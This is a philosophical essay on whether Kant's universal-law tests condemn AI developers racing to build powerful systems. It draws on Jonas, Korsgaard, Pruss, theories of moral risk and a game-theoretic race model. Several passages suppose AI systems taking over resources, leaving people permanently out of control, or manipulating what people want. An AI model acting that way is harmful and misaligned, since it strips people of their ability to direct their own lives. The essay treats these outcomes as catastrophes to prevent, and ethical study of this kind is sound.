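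Jonas thought that Kant's formula could not supply this duty because it tests only whether reason is consistent with itself. Given a community of rational agents, we ask whether all of them could act in a certain way without contradiction. But there is no contradiction in the idea that humanity will one day end, and therefore none in the idea that people now living might gain their happiness in ways that prevent later generations from existing. Sacrificing the living for the unborn is equally free of contradiction. Jonas argued that consistency can govern what happens within the series of generations, but only metaphysics can show that the series ought to continue.

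Jonas's replacement imperative is to act so that the effects of one's action are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He also worded it three other ways: we should not destroy the future possibility of such life, we should not compromise the conditions for humanity's indefinite continuation on earth, and we should include "the future wholeness of Man" among the things we will. He admitted that a person could violate this imperative without contradicting himself. Kant's universalized world is imaginary, whereas Jonas was concerned with what societies actually do together and its effects over time. He therefore addressed his imperative to public policy and left private conduct to the older kind of ethics.

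Jonas is right about the first test on the logical reading, since a universal law of capabilities research is conceivable even if following it kills everyone. But he reduces Kant's whole question of what one "can will" to logical compatibility. Kant accepted that a world without mutual help is conceivable and still denied that anyone could rationally will it. Jonas would have to show that a rational agent could will the end of humanity, and he mostly asserts it, saying that he can will the present good at the expense of the future good.

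Whether a developer can will this depends on who bears the loss. Suppose everyone alive today agreed to live long and pleasant lives and have no children. No living person would lose the ability to act, and people who never exist have no will that the law could contradict. Jonas's objection succeeds here, except that the living could no longer achieve ends that depend on later generations, such as endowing a hospital. But the AI catastrophe assumed above kills or disempowers people who already have plans. If a developer wills that the future good be sacrificed for the present good, and the catastrophe comes in ten years, he will be among the people it harms.

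In *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a dissertation on Jonas, Tiarsmith (2013) tries to justify protecting future generations without relying on metaphysics. He argues against Jan Narveson, who held that whether humanity continues to exist is a matter of preference. Narveson thought that morality does not require us to create more duties for ourselves. We must keep our promises, for example, but we need not make as many as possible. Tiarsmith replies that a moral principle cannot be neutral about its own continued existence, because if it is a matter of taste whether morality continues, we have no reason to obey it now. He concludes that any valid principle must require us to preserve beings who can have obligations.

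This argument overlooks that a principle can apply to everyone who exists without requiring that anyone exist, just as a person can hold the maxim of helping the needy in a world where nobody is in need. Someone can believe that lying is wrong for any person at any time and have no opinion about whether there should be people in the year 3000. Tiarsmith also grants that his argument assumes some objectively valid ethics, which he does not try to establish.

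He is more persuasive about theories that give us duties only to future people who will actually exist. On such theories, it is wrong to leave later generations a ruined world, but not wrong to ruin it so badly that there are no later generations. The second test has a similar gap, since it protects the unborn only to the extent that living people have ends that depend on them.

### Whether loss of control fits the test better

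A Kantian can argue that a developer who wills a law leading to human extinction contradicts his own present will, because he already has plans for next year that the law would prevent him from carrying out. This is a reply to the objection that extinction frustrates nobody because nobody is left to be frustrated. The objection doesn't apply to loss of control, because people would still be alive with ends they could not pursue.

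In a harsh version, AI systems take the land and energy they need, and people's plans succeed only when those plans don't get in the way. People are then about as ineffective as they would be in a world without mutual help, and they stay that way permanently.

In a gentler version of losing control, the AI systems keep people healthy and amused and forbid very little. A woman who wants to garden, raise children and play chess might achieve more of her ends than she does now. Most people already have almost no say in how their country or its economy runs, yet they can still act for their own purposes. A Kantian who says this kind of loss of control makes people ineffective has to explain why living under a distant government doesn't.

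The better argument appeals to the freedom to adopt new ends. Because the woman cannot predict her future ends, she may come to want something the systems refuse. Under a government she dislikes, she can organize, emigrate or wait for the ruler to die, but if the loss of control is permanent, nothing she does can reverse it. Permanence matters more here than the extent of the loss. A patient can rationally will to give up all control under anesthesia because she expects to get it back in a few hours.

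A defender of the gentle world could reply that an excellent servant is the best means to one's ends, whatever they turn out to be. This is true of a servant one can dismiss. People would not have lost control if the systems granted every wish, including the wish to be rid of them. If the systems refused only that wish, people would have lost just one possible end, though an important one. Korsgaard's sketch does not settle whether losing it is enough for a contradiction.

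The systems might also change what people want. Jonas had a similar worry about giving schoolchildren drugs to make them want to learn, or using electrodes in the brain to calm aggression. Whenever we bypass "the human way of dealing with human problems", he wrote, we move further from responsible subjects toward "programmed behavior systems". People who had learned to want only what their AI systems provided would never feel that their purposes had been frustrated. Jonas's imperative rules out this outcome because it protects genuine human life, not just survival. The second test can rule it out too, because it depends on what the developer can will now. He would have to will that his ends be replaced with ones he did not choose, while still willing the means to his current ends.

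Wilson would judge some of these outcomes more strictly. He uses Kant's later distinction between moral health and moral prosperity. Perfect duties protect a person's capacity to govern herself by reason, and imperfect duties help her exercise it effectively. On his reading, a maxim fails the first test if, as a law, it would destroy rational agency, and the second if it would only hamper that agency. A maxim of drinking oneself into a stupor for pleasure fails the first test because human reason depends on a working body. Extinction would then be a contradiction in conception, and so would any loss of control that left people unable to direct their own lives. The gentle version might only be a contradiction in the will.

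Wilson complains that Korsgaard's account makes it hard to see why failing the first test is more serious than failing the second, since a maxim that fails either test defeats a purpose. The criticism is fair, and his own ranking is attractive if we think that killing everyone must be worse than neglecting one's talents. But he does not defend the first test against Jonas, who can easily conceive of a world without rational agents. Wilson means that a maxim of killing everyone could not be a law for beings who pursue ends, which is close to saying that they could not will it.

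### The case against never developing AI

The second test also counts against giving up AI altogether. Kant's example is a man who neglects his useful talents to enjoy himself. Kant thought that a world of such people could exist, but that a rational being necessarily wills the development of his capacities, because they serve all sorts of possible purposes. The duty to help others has a similar basis, because I may one day need help myself. I may also fall ill with a disease I cannot foresee. If AI could find drugs that human researchers would miss, a law that nobody ever develops it would remove a means I may need.

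The argument from talents is the weaker of the two. A mathematician who refuses to work on AI need not neglect her gifts, since she can use them to study epidemics or forecast the weather. Korsgaard speaks more broadly of developing "human talents and powers", and we could count AI among those powers. But people would still have plenty of other powers without AI, such as those they used to eradicate smallpox, so giving up AI would not mean giving up means in general.

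The argument from help is stronger where AI is the only means of helping. Suppose that only research using AI could cure a certain disease, and that this research was safe. A person who still refused to develop AI would be willing a law that leaves him without a cure if he catches the disease.

This argument works only against a maxim of refusing to develop AI regardless of its dangers or benefits. If the maxim is "To avoid a catastrophe, I will not develop AI that could cause one," people can still build safe medical tools. They might have to give up a cure that required a dangerous system, but they would do so to stay alive and in control, which they need for all their other ends. The camp that Scott Alexander describes as wanting to pause or ban AI research is worried about catastrophe, so its members can hold this narrower maxim.

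| Maxim | Universalized world | Verdict on the second test |
|---|---|---|
| Advance AI capabilities as fast as I can, whatever the danger | By assumption, everyone dies or loses control | Fails |
| Never develop AI, however useful and safe it would be | Nobody gets the help that only AI could give | Fails if there is such help |
| Develop useful AI only where it endangers nobody's life or control | People have the safe tools and avoid the catastrophe | Passes |
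| Refuse to develop AI that could cause a catastrophe | People have the safe tools but go without some benefits | Passes |

A developer might also accept some deaths in return for a larger number of cures. Kleingeld considers the maxim of using a few people, without their consent, to save a greater number. If surgeons secretly killed healthy passers-by for their organs, more people would live longer. On Korsgaard's account, people would then still have the means to their essential purposes, so the maxim would pass. Kleingeld regards this as a serious flaw. On Kleingeld's own reading the maxim fails, because anyone who willed it as a law would will that others kill him whenever this saved more lives. Korsgaard and Kleingeld would therefore disagree about a company that released a system certain to kill a thousand people and cure a million.

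### What a duty with latitude can forbid

It isn't obvious that the second test can forbid any particular training run (the weeks or months of computing that produce a new AI model), because a maxim that fails it violates only an imperfect duty, which leaves latitude in how to fulfill it. A founder who gave up the profit maxim might adopt the end of keeping people alive and in control of their own affairs. If he paid for safety research in the spring, he could say that he was doing his duty when he started a large training run in the autumn.

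Tiarsmith points out that a duty to preserve humanity is also vague because it falls on people collectively, so each person has to ask when it becomes his own. He observes that humanity could probably survive even the most extravagant use of resources by one person if everyone else used less. A founder could likewise argue that his use of computing power for a run is safe enough as long as his rivals hold back. Tiarsmith finds a similar difficulty with having children, since any one person may decline to do so but the whole species may not. Jonas would answer that public policy must set the limit, because no individual can work it out from his own share.

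But suppose a single training run would certainly kill everyone. A founder's maxim would be "To achieve X, I will start this run," and it fails whatever X is, because the run destroys everyone's ability to pursue any end. Nobody could start the run on a permissible maxim, so by Pogge and Nyholm's proposal for judging actions, nobody may start it. Korsgaard suggests another way to reach this verdict. The second test can show that people must have certain ends, and there are some ends they must never act against. She thinks this may be the source of what Kant called perfect duties of virtue, such as the duty not to commit suicide.

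Dietrichson's infanticide case raised the same problem. Kleingeld (2019), in *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, reports that the difficulty has led Kantians to rely partly on other principles when they discuss murder. Like some others, she denies that people may sometimes act on a maxim that fails only the second test. This seems right for the founder of the fatal run too, because latitude about how much to do for other people's safety does not include permission to sometimes kill them.

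Korsgaard's point about enforcement is harder to answer, since she holds that the state cannot enforce even a perfect duty of virtue. If the second test were the whole case against the founder, his only fault would be lacking a virtue he ought to have, and a court would have no ground for stopping his run. That is too weak a verdict on someone about to kill everyone.

Most training runs, by contrast, each add to what developers can do, and nobody knows which one will make their combined capabilities dangerous. A founder who gives up the profit maxim, spends money on safety every year and still starts the next run may be contributing to a catastrophe, but he has not clearly violated a duty that lets him choose when and how much to do.

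## When catastrophe is only a probability

The arguments against the profit maxim have so far relied on the premise that a universal race would certainly kill everyone. Few people believe that. Most people who fear a catastrophe think only that it could happen, and a founder can reply that he is taking a risk, as people in business always do.

### Ten developers at 2 percent each

In an example with invented numbers, ten developers act on the profit maxim, and each runs a 2 percent risk of causing the catastrophe. If the risks are independent, meaning that one developer's outcome doesn't change the odds of another's, the chance that all ten avoid causing it is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent. Together they run a risk of about 18 percent.

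A founder who considers only his own choice counts only the risk he adds, which is less than two percentage points, because the risk would still be almost 17 percent if he stopped and the other nine developers continued. But in the universalized world all ten race, and he has to will the whole 18 percent risk.

The 18 percent figure assumes that the ten companies' risks are independent. If all ten use the same training methods, and those methods are either safe or not, the companies will probably succeed or fail together, and the joint risk could be little more than 2 percent. The joint risk could also exceed 18 percent if each company's progress pushes the others to hurry. The calculation covers only one round. If the ten ran the same risk every year, the chance of disaster would pass 60 percent in five years and 99 percent in twenty-three. That nearly restores the certainty of the earlier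 arguments, but only if developers learn nothing about safety in that time. The same arithmetic would also count against driving, because even a small risk of a fatal crash becomes nearly certain over enough years.

Published estimates cannot simply replace the invented 2 percent. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but it included no probability. In February 2025, Elon Musk put the chance of annihilation at 20 percent. That September, Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things would go very badly, which may include disasters that most people survive. The Anthropic researcher who gave the same figure was estimating the chance that doing the work was a mistake.

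Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power gave a median answer of 5 percent. Others, asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 percent. An event cannot be less likely than one of the ways it could happen, so some of the difference probably reflects the wording of the questions.

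All these numbers are personal judgments about the future the researchers expect, including any regulation and safety research. Applying Kant's tests requires the probability of disaster if everyone able to do the research did it at full speed. That probability is presumably higher, but the researchers were not estimating it.

### Contradiction or gamble

Someone who wills an 18 percent chance of losing everything might be contradicting himself or only gambling. On Korsgaard's account, the first test depends on whether the action would still be a means to its purpose, and a means need not always work. A farmer who loses one harvest in five still sows in order to eat. Research that leads to profit about four times in five is a means to profit in the same sense, whereas the borrower's lie fails whenever lenders know that everyone tells it. The second test raises the same difficulty, since the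 founder has an 82 percent chance of keeping his ability to act at all.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that uncertainty is a problem for theories that forbid certain acts however much good they would do. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. An absolutist who forbids the intentional killing of innocent people needs to know whether the skier is doing it on purpose, but nobody can be sure. No amount of profit can outweigh a contradiction in Kant's sense either, so a Kantian also has to decide how probable the forbidden result must be for the prohibition to apply.

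If any risk to an essential purpose counted as a contradiction, no maxim would pass, including the maxim of refusing to build AI. Driving to work would be forbidden because the driver might die on the way. Staying at home would be forbidden too, since it is also risky and people would starve if nobody ever left the house. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes the same problem for the view that breaking a promise is always wrong. If it is also wrong to take any risk of breaking one, then everything a person might do is wrong, because any act might break a promise she has forgotten.

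If the tests count only outcomes that are certain, they condemn almost nothing. A founder could answer the argument from catastrophe by pointing to a one-in-a-thousand chance that things turn out well. Huemer objects that such an absolute rule would almost never apply, which defeats its purpose. Kant could not accept the standard either, because the borrower's maxim would pass if there were a single gullible lender.

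Korsgaard's account of willing an end gives no reason to ignore risks of catastrophe below 5 percent rather than below 1 or 20, so a critic could get the verdict he wanted by choosing the threshold. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues against ignoring improbable possibilities, partly because the result depends on how one divides them up. Under a 1 percent threshold, a founder could split his 2 percent risk into twenty possible accidents of a tenth of a percent each and then disregard all of them.

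Thresholds also give odd results when risks add up. Jackson and Smith, like Huemer, object that a threshold can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Suppose the chance that each of two skiers is innocent is just below the threshold, but the chance that at least one is innocent is above it. Then one may shoot either skier, but not both. Similarly, if the threshold is 5 percent and each developer runs an independent 2 percent risk, two developers have a joint risk of about 4 percent, which is below the threshold, but three have a joint risk of almost 6 percent, which is above it.

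A Kantian can handle small individual risks of catastrophe better than other absolutists can, because she judges the maxim as a law for everyone in the stated circumstances. She therefore always considers the developers' combined risk, and no developer is permitted to go ahead just because his own risk is only 2 percent. But permission then depends on how many people are in those circumstances. Two companies might race innocently until a third joined, and then all three would be doing wrong. This isn't absurd, since a lake can support two fishing boats but not twenty, but she still has to say where the limit lies.

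### Replies to the problem of risk

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, denies that a Kantian should multiply probabilities. In his view, moral rules apply to kinds of action, and uncertainty changes which action a person performs. Someone who fires a gun without knowing whether he will hit anyone is endangering people, which has its own rule and is not a fraction of a killing. As an illustration, Tenenbaum suggests that one may endanger a life only to secure a very significant good, but may impose trivial risks for small goods.

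He also does not think that endangering someone just means exposing them to a probability of harm within a certain range. He describes himself as a poor driver and a far worse shot. A passenger in his car may be more likely to die than a man he shoots at a few times from ten meters away, yet only the shooting counts as endangering someone.

His most useful example for AI is a llama owner who charges children to pet his llama and knows that it doesn't spit. He then learns that one little girl has an allergy so severe that llama spit would leave her in agony for the rest of her life. He has no new evidence about the llama, but it now seems wrong to say that he knows it won't spit, and he should not let her near it. The stakes are far higher for a founder who says he knows his AI system is safe. Evidence that would justify releasing a photo editor might not justify his saying that he knows a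 system won't kill everyone.

Under this description, the Kantian's maxim becomes "To make a profit, I will endanger everyone." In the universalized world, the danger comes from far more than ten AI companies, because anyone who could make money by endangering the founder's life would do so. His airline would skip repairs, and his pharmacist would sell whatever was cheapest. The joint risk is therefore much greater than 18 percent, although the founder might still survive and enjoy his profit. Redescribing the action removes the need for a number in the maxim, but leaves open whether a very bad gamble counts as a contradiction.

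Tenenbaum also admits a difficulty about repeated risks. A soldier resolves to shoot only people he knows to be attackers, and each time he does know it. But he also knows that in a long war he will eventually make a mistake. He is permitted to fight if he considers each shot separately, but it seems he is not if he considers the whole war. Tenenbaum calls it absurd that the soldier's permission should depend on which he considers. Similarly, a company can be confident about each release and still expect that one of the next hundred will go wrong.

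Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, tries to settle the general dispute by proof. A theory that judges an act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities cannot at once forbid some risks, permit others, reach a verdict in every case and treat morally equivalent acts alike, because permitted risks can always accumulate into a forbidden one. He argues that theories can avoid this problem if they compare an act with its alternatives. If one act is less wrongful than another and otherwise equally good, only the less wrongful one is permissible.

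Applied to AI, Lee-Stronach's solution would forbid a company to run a 2 percent risk of catastrophe if it could earn the same return at 1 percent. We judge drivers in much the same way when we blame a man for speeding because he could have arrived safely ten minutes later, without first deciding what chance of a crash is too high. But Kant's tests examine one maxim at a time, so a Kantian who adopted this solution would be adding a comparison of alternatives to them.

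Bjorndahl, London and Zollman (2017) make a more modest proposal in *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. They ask how Kantians can respect the difference in value between persons and things when almost any pursuit of material benefit carries some risk to persons, and they suggest treating some risks as morally insignificant. The risk of driving carefully to work might qualify, but it is hard to believe that a 2 percent risk to everyone alive would.

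### Security instead of likelihood

Korsgaard requires that the means to an essential purpose become unavailable, but she does not seem to require certainty that this will happen. She finds a contradiction in killing to get a job, even though the murderer only runs a risk of being killed in turn, and some such murderers would presumably keep their posts until they retired. Her reason is that the murderer wants the job to be secure.

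A contradiction might therefore require only that universal practice take away security, even if the person would probably still get what he wants. But it is hard to explain security without returning to a threshold. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, distinguishes two conceptions of risk, one based on probability and the other on what normally happens. Roughly, a danger is remote in the second sense if it could come about only through something abnormal that would need explaining. Suppose a man will lose his savings if one particular ticket in a thousand is drawn. He will very probably keep them, but the drawing of that ticket would need no special explanation, and few people would call his savings secure.

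This plausibly explains why driving differs from the race. If a careful driver dies on the way to work, something has usually gone wrong, such as a drunk in the other lane or a failed brake. But if ten companies train powerful systems whose aims nobody knows how to check, and one system turns out to be hostile, that is roughly what one would expect to happen sometimes. The founder's life and plans are then insecure even if the odds favor him, so his maxim fails both tests at an 18 percent risk of catastrophe, and arguably at 2 percent. If developers understood their systems as well as engineers understand bridges, a catastrophe would call for an explanation, and the maxim might pass.

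But the account is too strict about lotteries. Even one ticket in ten billion would leave the man insecure, although nobody would worry about it. It may be too lenient in other cases, since a disaster that requires an abnormal event could still be fairly likely if such events are common. People also knowingly accept insecurity in many things, including their investments. A Kantian has to argue that a rational agent cannot accept insecurity in the ability to act, because everything else depends on that ability. That argument is better than choosing a percentage, though it will not persuade a founder who is comfortable with long odds.

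### Kant's smallpox question

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), after condemning suicide, Kant asks whether a person may be inoculated against smallpox. Eighteenth-century doctors did this by deliberately infecting people with material from a smallpox patient, which usually caused a milder illness but sometimes killed. Kant observes that the person endangers his life in order to preserve it, and that he is "in a far more doubtful situation" than a sailor in a storm, because the sailor did not cause the storm (quoted in Schulting 2025). Kant does not say there whether inoculation is permitted. A count later wrote to him about whether it was moral.

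Kant did not mention the odds, though inoculation was much less dangerous than catching smallpox naturally. He seems troubled that the person brings the danger on himself. A founder does this too, and also brings it on everybody else, who may not have agreed to it. In the person's favor, Kant mentions that he risks his life in order to preserve it.

This suggests another way to separate gambles from contradictions, though Kant does not draw it out. An agent may be able to risk an essential purpose without contradiction if the risk serves that same purpose. Surgery that risks a patient's life to save it passes, and so would a risky AI system that was humanity's only protection against a worse danger. A founder who races for profit fails, because he risks his ability to pursue any end for the sake of profit, an end that depends on that ability. The careful-lead maxim resembles inoculation,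 since the racer creates a dangerous system to protect people from a more dangerous one. But the racer's system then has to be safer than the one it guards against, and if everyone races, both may become more dangerous.

The suggestion is too strict as it stands, because it condemns climbing a mountain for fun. It may also go beyond what Kant meant in the passage. In *Kant's Casuistical Questions*, Ramsauer (2026) reads the eight short sections where Kant raises such puzzles about particular duties as descriptions of typical moral difficulties. A person has to understand the sources of these difficulties, somewhat as a patient does in therapy. On that reading, Kant may have wanted readers to examine why they were willing to take the risk, rather than to find a rule for calculating it.

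### Why prudence does not stop the race

Self-interest alone may not stop the founder, even if the catastrophe would be so bad that a small chance of it should make him stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows why, using a model in which two players race to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first is the leader and takes the prize. With some probability the system is unsafe, and then both players suffer the same catastrophe.

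Write V for the prize, I for the cost of deploying, D for each player's loss in a catastrophe and π for the probability that the system is safe. If the winner takes everything, the players can expect:

- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

Each player compares leading with following by subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's. The loss from catastrophe is the same in both payoffs and cancels, which leaves πV − I. The table shows this difference for invented values, with a prize of 100, a cost of 10 and an 82 percent chance of safety.

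| Loss to each player in a catastrophe | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −108 | −180 | 72 |
| 2,000 | −288 | −360 | 72 |
| 10,000 | −1,728 | −1,800 | 72 |

Both players expect to lose, yet each does better by deploying first. In the top row, leading is better than following once the prize exceeds about 12, but deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the prize exceeds about 232. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this range by raising the upper value while leaving the lower one unchanged.

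A player who thinks he is more careful than his rival has an even stronger reason to race. Tan calls the added advantage a "saviour premium", equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If the leader in the top row believed that his own system had a 90 percent chance of being safe and his rival's 82 percent, his advantage would rise from 72 to 160. The premium grows with D, so the careful-lead maxim appeals most to those who fear the catastrophe most.

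The cancellation depends on assuming that somebody will deploy and that the risk is the same whoever does. In the illustration with ten independent developers, each one who drops out lowers the risk by almost two percentage points, so the catastrophe does not cancel completely. If D were large enough, a selfish founder would stop. Tan also discusses a more hopeful model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which two players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. Mutual restraint becomes stable in that model once the expected loss from disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that his own model describes a race already under way, in which a player can no longer expect the other to hold back.

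Prudence therefore gives a founder reason to stop only in some circumstances, and where Tan's assumptions hold, it gives him reason to race. That reasoning depends on treating his rival's conduct as fixed, which he can no longer do once he universalizes his maxim. He must then will that both of them race, along with the expected loss of 180 in the top row. Tan's social planner, who adds up the losses of both players, would deploy only if the prize exceeded about 451. But the planner only weighs losses against gains. To find a contradiction in the founder's will, a Kantian still needs the claim that a rational agent cannot give up security in his own ability to act.

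## Acting when rivals will not hold back

A founder who holds the careful-lead maxim can complain that Kant's tests treat him unfairly. He would gladly stop if everyone else did. He races only because his rivals are reckless, so he may wonder why he should imagine a world where everyone acts on his principle. Kant's readers have long made a similar complaint, usually about the case of the murderer at the door.

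### The murderer at the door

In a short 1797 essay on lying from altruistic motives, Kant says you must not lie to a murderer who asks whether your friend, whom he is hunting, is in your house. Suppose you say your friend is out, and your friend has in fact slipped out without your noticing. If the murderer then meets him in the street and kills him, Kant thinks you could justly be accused of causing his death.

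Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, argues that Kant's own formula of universal law permits lying to a murderer to protect a friend. Most lies fail the first test because nobody would believe them if everyone told them. But a murderer who wants information from you has to hide his purpose, and he thinks he has succeeded. Even if he knows that everyone lies to murderers, he expects the truth from you because he assumes you take him for an ordinary visitor. The lie would therefore still protect your friend if everyone told it.

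The permission to lie comes from the murderer's deception, not from the evil of his purpose. Korsgaard accepts the odd consequences. Suppose a philanthropist pretends to be taking a survey so that he can find suitable people to give money to. If you see through him, her argument permits you to lie to get the money, because he too has put himself in a "morally unprotected position". She thinks it would be better, though, to tell him that you know. But if a murderer announces what he wants, he will expect a lie, and the argument no longer works. Korsgaard thinks you should then refuse to answer, unless he forces an answer out of you.

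Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, replies to Korsgaard that the murderer could work out that you are lying. In the universalized world, everyone lies to murderers, and he knows that he is one. Korsgaard's argument works only if the maxim is to lie to people one believes to be murderers. Pruss thinks the maxim is simply to lie to murderers, just as someone who wants to learn from the wise wants teachers who really are wise.

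Pruss supports this with a medical example. A drug cures an unpleasant disease but kills people who have a rarer one, and even good doctors confuse the two. If every doctor prescribed the drug to patients who seemed to have the first disease, the deaths would outweigh the relief, so a maxim of making people happier this way would defeat its purpose. Yet a doctor who knows her patient has the first disease does nothing wrong by prescribing it. He concludes that a maxim should mention the disease itself, not the doctor's belief about it.

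A serious drawback of Pruss's view is that people in the universalized world would lie even to murderers they had no reason to suspect. Pruss accepts this, arguing that Kant imagines the maxim as a law of nature, which people could follow without choosing to. Korsgaard also has a partial answer in a footnote. She would announce that she will say whatever conceals the truth, rather than always say the opposite of the truth. A murderer who knows this learns nothing from her and has to look elsewhere. If her purpose is to avoid helping him, she achieves it even if he isn't deceived.

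Pruss's view would help the careful-lead maxim by excluding overconfident founders from the universalized world, since the maxim would apply only when rivals really are less careful. But two companies that really are more careful than a third would still use up each other's time for precautions. A founder also cannot easily tell whether he is like the doctor who knows or the one who only thinks she knows.

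### Rivals who can see

The lie to the murderer at the door works because he does not know that you have recognized him. An AI company cannot hide that it is racing. Its rivals see its new models, hiring and fundraising, and they hurry in response. The founder says that reckless developers will otherwise lead, but their speed is partly a response to his own, so his racing adds to the danger it is meant to prevent, which the lie does not do.

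A reckless developer also might not be deceiving anyone. If he says openly that he thinks the danger is exaggerated and that he intends to build as fast as he can, he is more like a murderer who announces his purpose, and Korsgaard's argument does not cover that case.

Racing also differs from the lie in whom it harms. Korsgaard defends the lie as resistance to someone who is trying to use your honesty as a tool, and its purpose is to stop him. Racing leaves the reckless developer free to continue and adds another dangerous project, which endangers people who have deceived nobody.

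### Whether the founder could announce his maxim

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant offers a test for actions that affect other people's rights. Such an action is unjust if the person doing it could not make his maxim public without defeating his own aim. Kant thinks that if everyone would resist a plan on hearing of it, this can only be because the plan threatens everyone with injustice. Korsgaard says that the lie to the murderer passes this test too, since you can announce that you lie to murderers and still deceive one who thinks you don't know he is a murderer.

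One of Kant's examples resembles the AI race. A weak state fears a neighbor that has grown very powerful and wonders whether it may join with allies to attack first, although the neighbor has done nothing to it. If the weak state declared its maxim of attacking first, the neighbor would strike before it could, and the feared disaster would come sooner. Kant therefore calls the maxim unjust.

Developers have declared the careful-lead maxim, or something like it, for years, and they are still racing. Announcing it may encourage rivals to hurry, but rivals can see the racing anyway, so the announcement makes little difference. The test reveals more about founders whose stated purpose is not their real one. A founder who says he wants a careful developer to lead, but would race just as hard against an equally careful rival, could not admit this without losing the trust of people who joined him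 because they cared about safety.

Passing Kant's publicity test proves little because, as he warns, someone with decisive power has no need to hide his maxims. A company three years ahead of its rivals could publish a plan to dominate the world economy and still carry it out. Kant also argues that a people could not announce, when founding a state, that it would rise against a tyrant, because the ruler would then not be supreme, but that the ruler can announce that he will execute the leaders of any revolt. This is hard to accept as a verdict on tyranny, and it suggests that the test rules out secret plans by the weak more readily than openly declared plans by the powerful.

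### Armies and assurance

Kant also described an arms race in the essay. He wanted states to abolish their standing armies because an army that is always ready for war threatens other states, and they all compete without limit to have more soldiers. Peace eventually costs more than a short war would, so states attack to end the expense. Kant thought that hoarding money would also provoke attacks if other states could tell how much there was. An AI company that borrows heavily to keep up with its rivals can face similar financial pressure to release a system before testing is finished.

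Kant allowed rulers to delay abolishing standing armies if circumstances require it, provided they keep the rule's purpose in view and do not postpone it forever. He also had no objection to citizens training from time to time to defend their country. Some of his other rules for states, such as the ban on using assassins and poisoners in war, apply immediately.

Kant goes further in the founder's favor on assurance. Where no common authority exists, he thinks that my neighbor wrongs me just by living next to me, because nothing protects me from him. I may demand that he join me under common laws or move away. In the Doctrine of Right, the first part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that nobody has to leave another person's possessions alone unless that person gives him equal assurance of doing the same. A founder could conclude that he need not hold back, since his rivals have given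 him no such assurance.

But Kant thinks people who lack assurance have a duty to create it. He grants that people who fight each other without common laws may do each other no injustice, because each is as badly disposed as the other. They still commit a more general wrong by showing no respect for the idea of right on which peace depends. The founder can appeal to the lack of assurance only if he is also trying to establish rules that bind him along with his rivals.

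The argument also fits governments better than companies. Kant says that if another person and I live under the same government, I may treat him as an enemy only if he has actively harmed me, because the state protects us both. Two American companies are under the same government, and either can ask it for rules, but the United States and China have no government above them. A founder could fairly reply that a state that refuses to regulate AI protects nobody from it, but he would then have to want the regulation.

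Kant was also suspicious of people who reason as the founder does. He lists, among the excuses of dishonest politicians, the claim that human nature forces us to use violence first or be conquered. He also condemns politicians who invent evil aims for other states, or who claim a right to undermine another state because it is likely to become dominant. In a footnote, he remarks that people think well of themselves and badly of others, each believing he would faithfully respect the law if he could be sure that everyone else would. Kant answers that we have to do what is right however other people act.

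### A minimum standard and an ideal

Korsgaard used Kant's rules for states as a model for individuals. She found that his two main formulas conflict over lying to the murderer. Universal law permits it, but the formula of humanity forbids every lie because the person deceived has no chance to agree to what is happening. To explain how both can be right, she borrowed an idea from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls first worked out what justice requires when everyone complies and conditions are favorable, then asked what to do when people don't comply or conditions are bad. In his theory, a very poor society may temporarily accept unequal liberties if this helps make equal liberty real for everyone, but it may never accept inequalities that simply oppress the people at the bottom.

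In Korsgaard's version, the formula of humanity is an ideal that we should live up to in ordinary life. When doing so would make us tools of evil, the ideal becomes a goal to work toward, just as peace remains the goal of a state that has to fight a war. The formula of universal law is a minimum that applies however bad the circumstances are, so nobody may do something that other people in the same circumstances could not also do.

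This theory gives a careful founder some freedom. If a reckless competitor is spying on his company, he may feed the spies false information, which the ideal would forbid. But he may not fall below the minimum, and racing falls below it while the leading companies are too close for any of them to take its precautions. If one careful company is far enough ahead for the careful-lead maxim to pass, the theory still requires the founder to choose the least objectionable means and to work for conditions in which nobody needs to race. Korsgaard also thinks regret is appropriate when we depart from the ideal, even if we were right to do so.

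Her theory is better than a rule that allows exceptions whenever the consequences would be "very bad". She objects that such a rule leaves us to decide how bad is bad enough, and that if very bad consequences justify an exception, it is hard to see why slightly bad ones do not. Under such a rule, founders who believe humanity's survival depends on their company could justify almost anything.

A drawback of the theory is that it can require a founder to stand aside while someone reckless wins. Korsgaard acknowledges a similar difficulty in Kant. He holds each person responsible only for her own part in events, so someone who truthfully tells a murderer where his victim is would not be responsible for the killing. Korsgaard finds it "grotesque" to stop at that conclusion. She can allow the lie because it would still work if everyone told it, but she cannot give the same answer for a founder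 whose only means of defense stops working when others use it.

If Pruss is right, both formulas forbid the lie, so the theory loses its main example. But Korsgaard thinks the formulas also disagree about using force against wrongdoers and about suicide in great misery.

### Disarming alone

Parfit calls the general difficulty the ideal world objection. Kant's formula seems to tell us to act as if everyone else will do the same, and this can be disastrous when they don't. Everyone could will that nobody use violence, but if only some people adopt that maxim, they are at the mercy of the rest.

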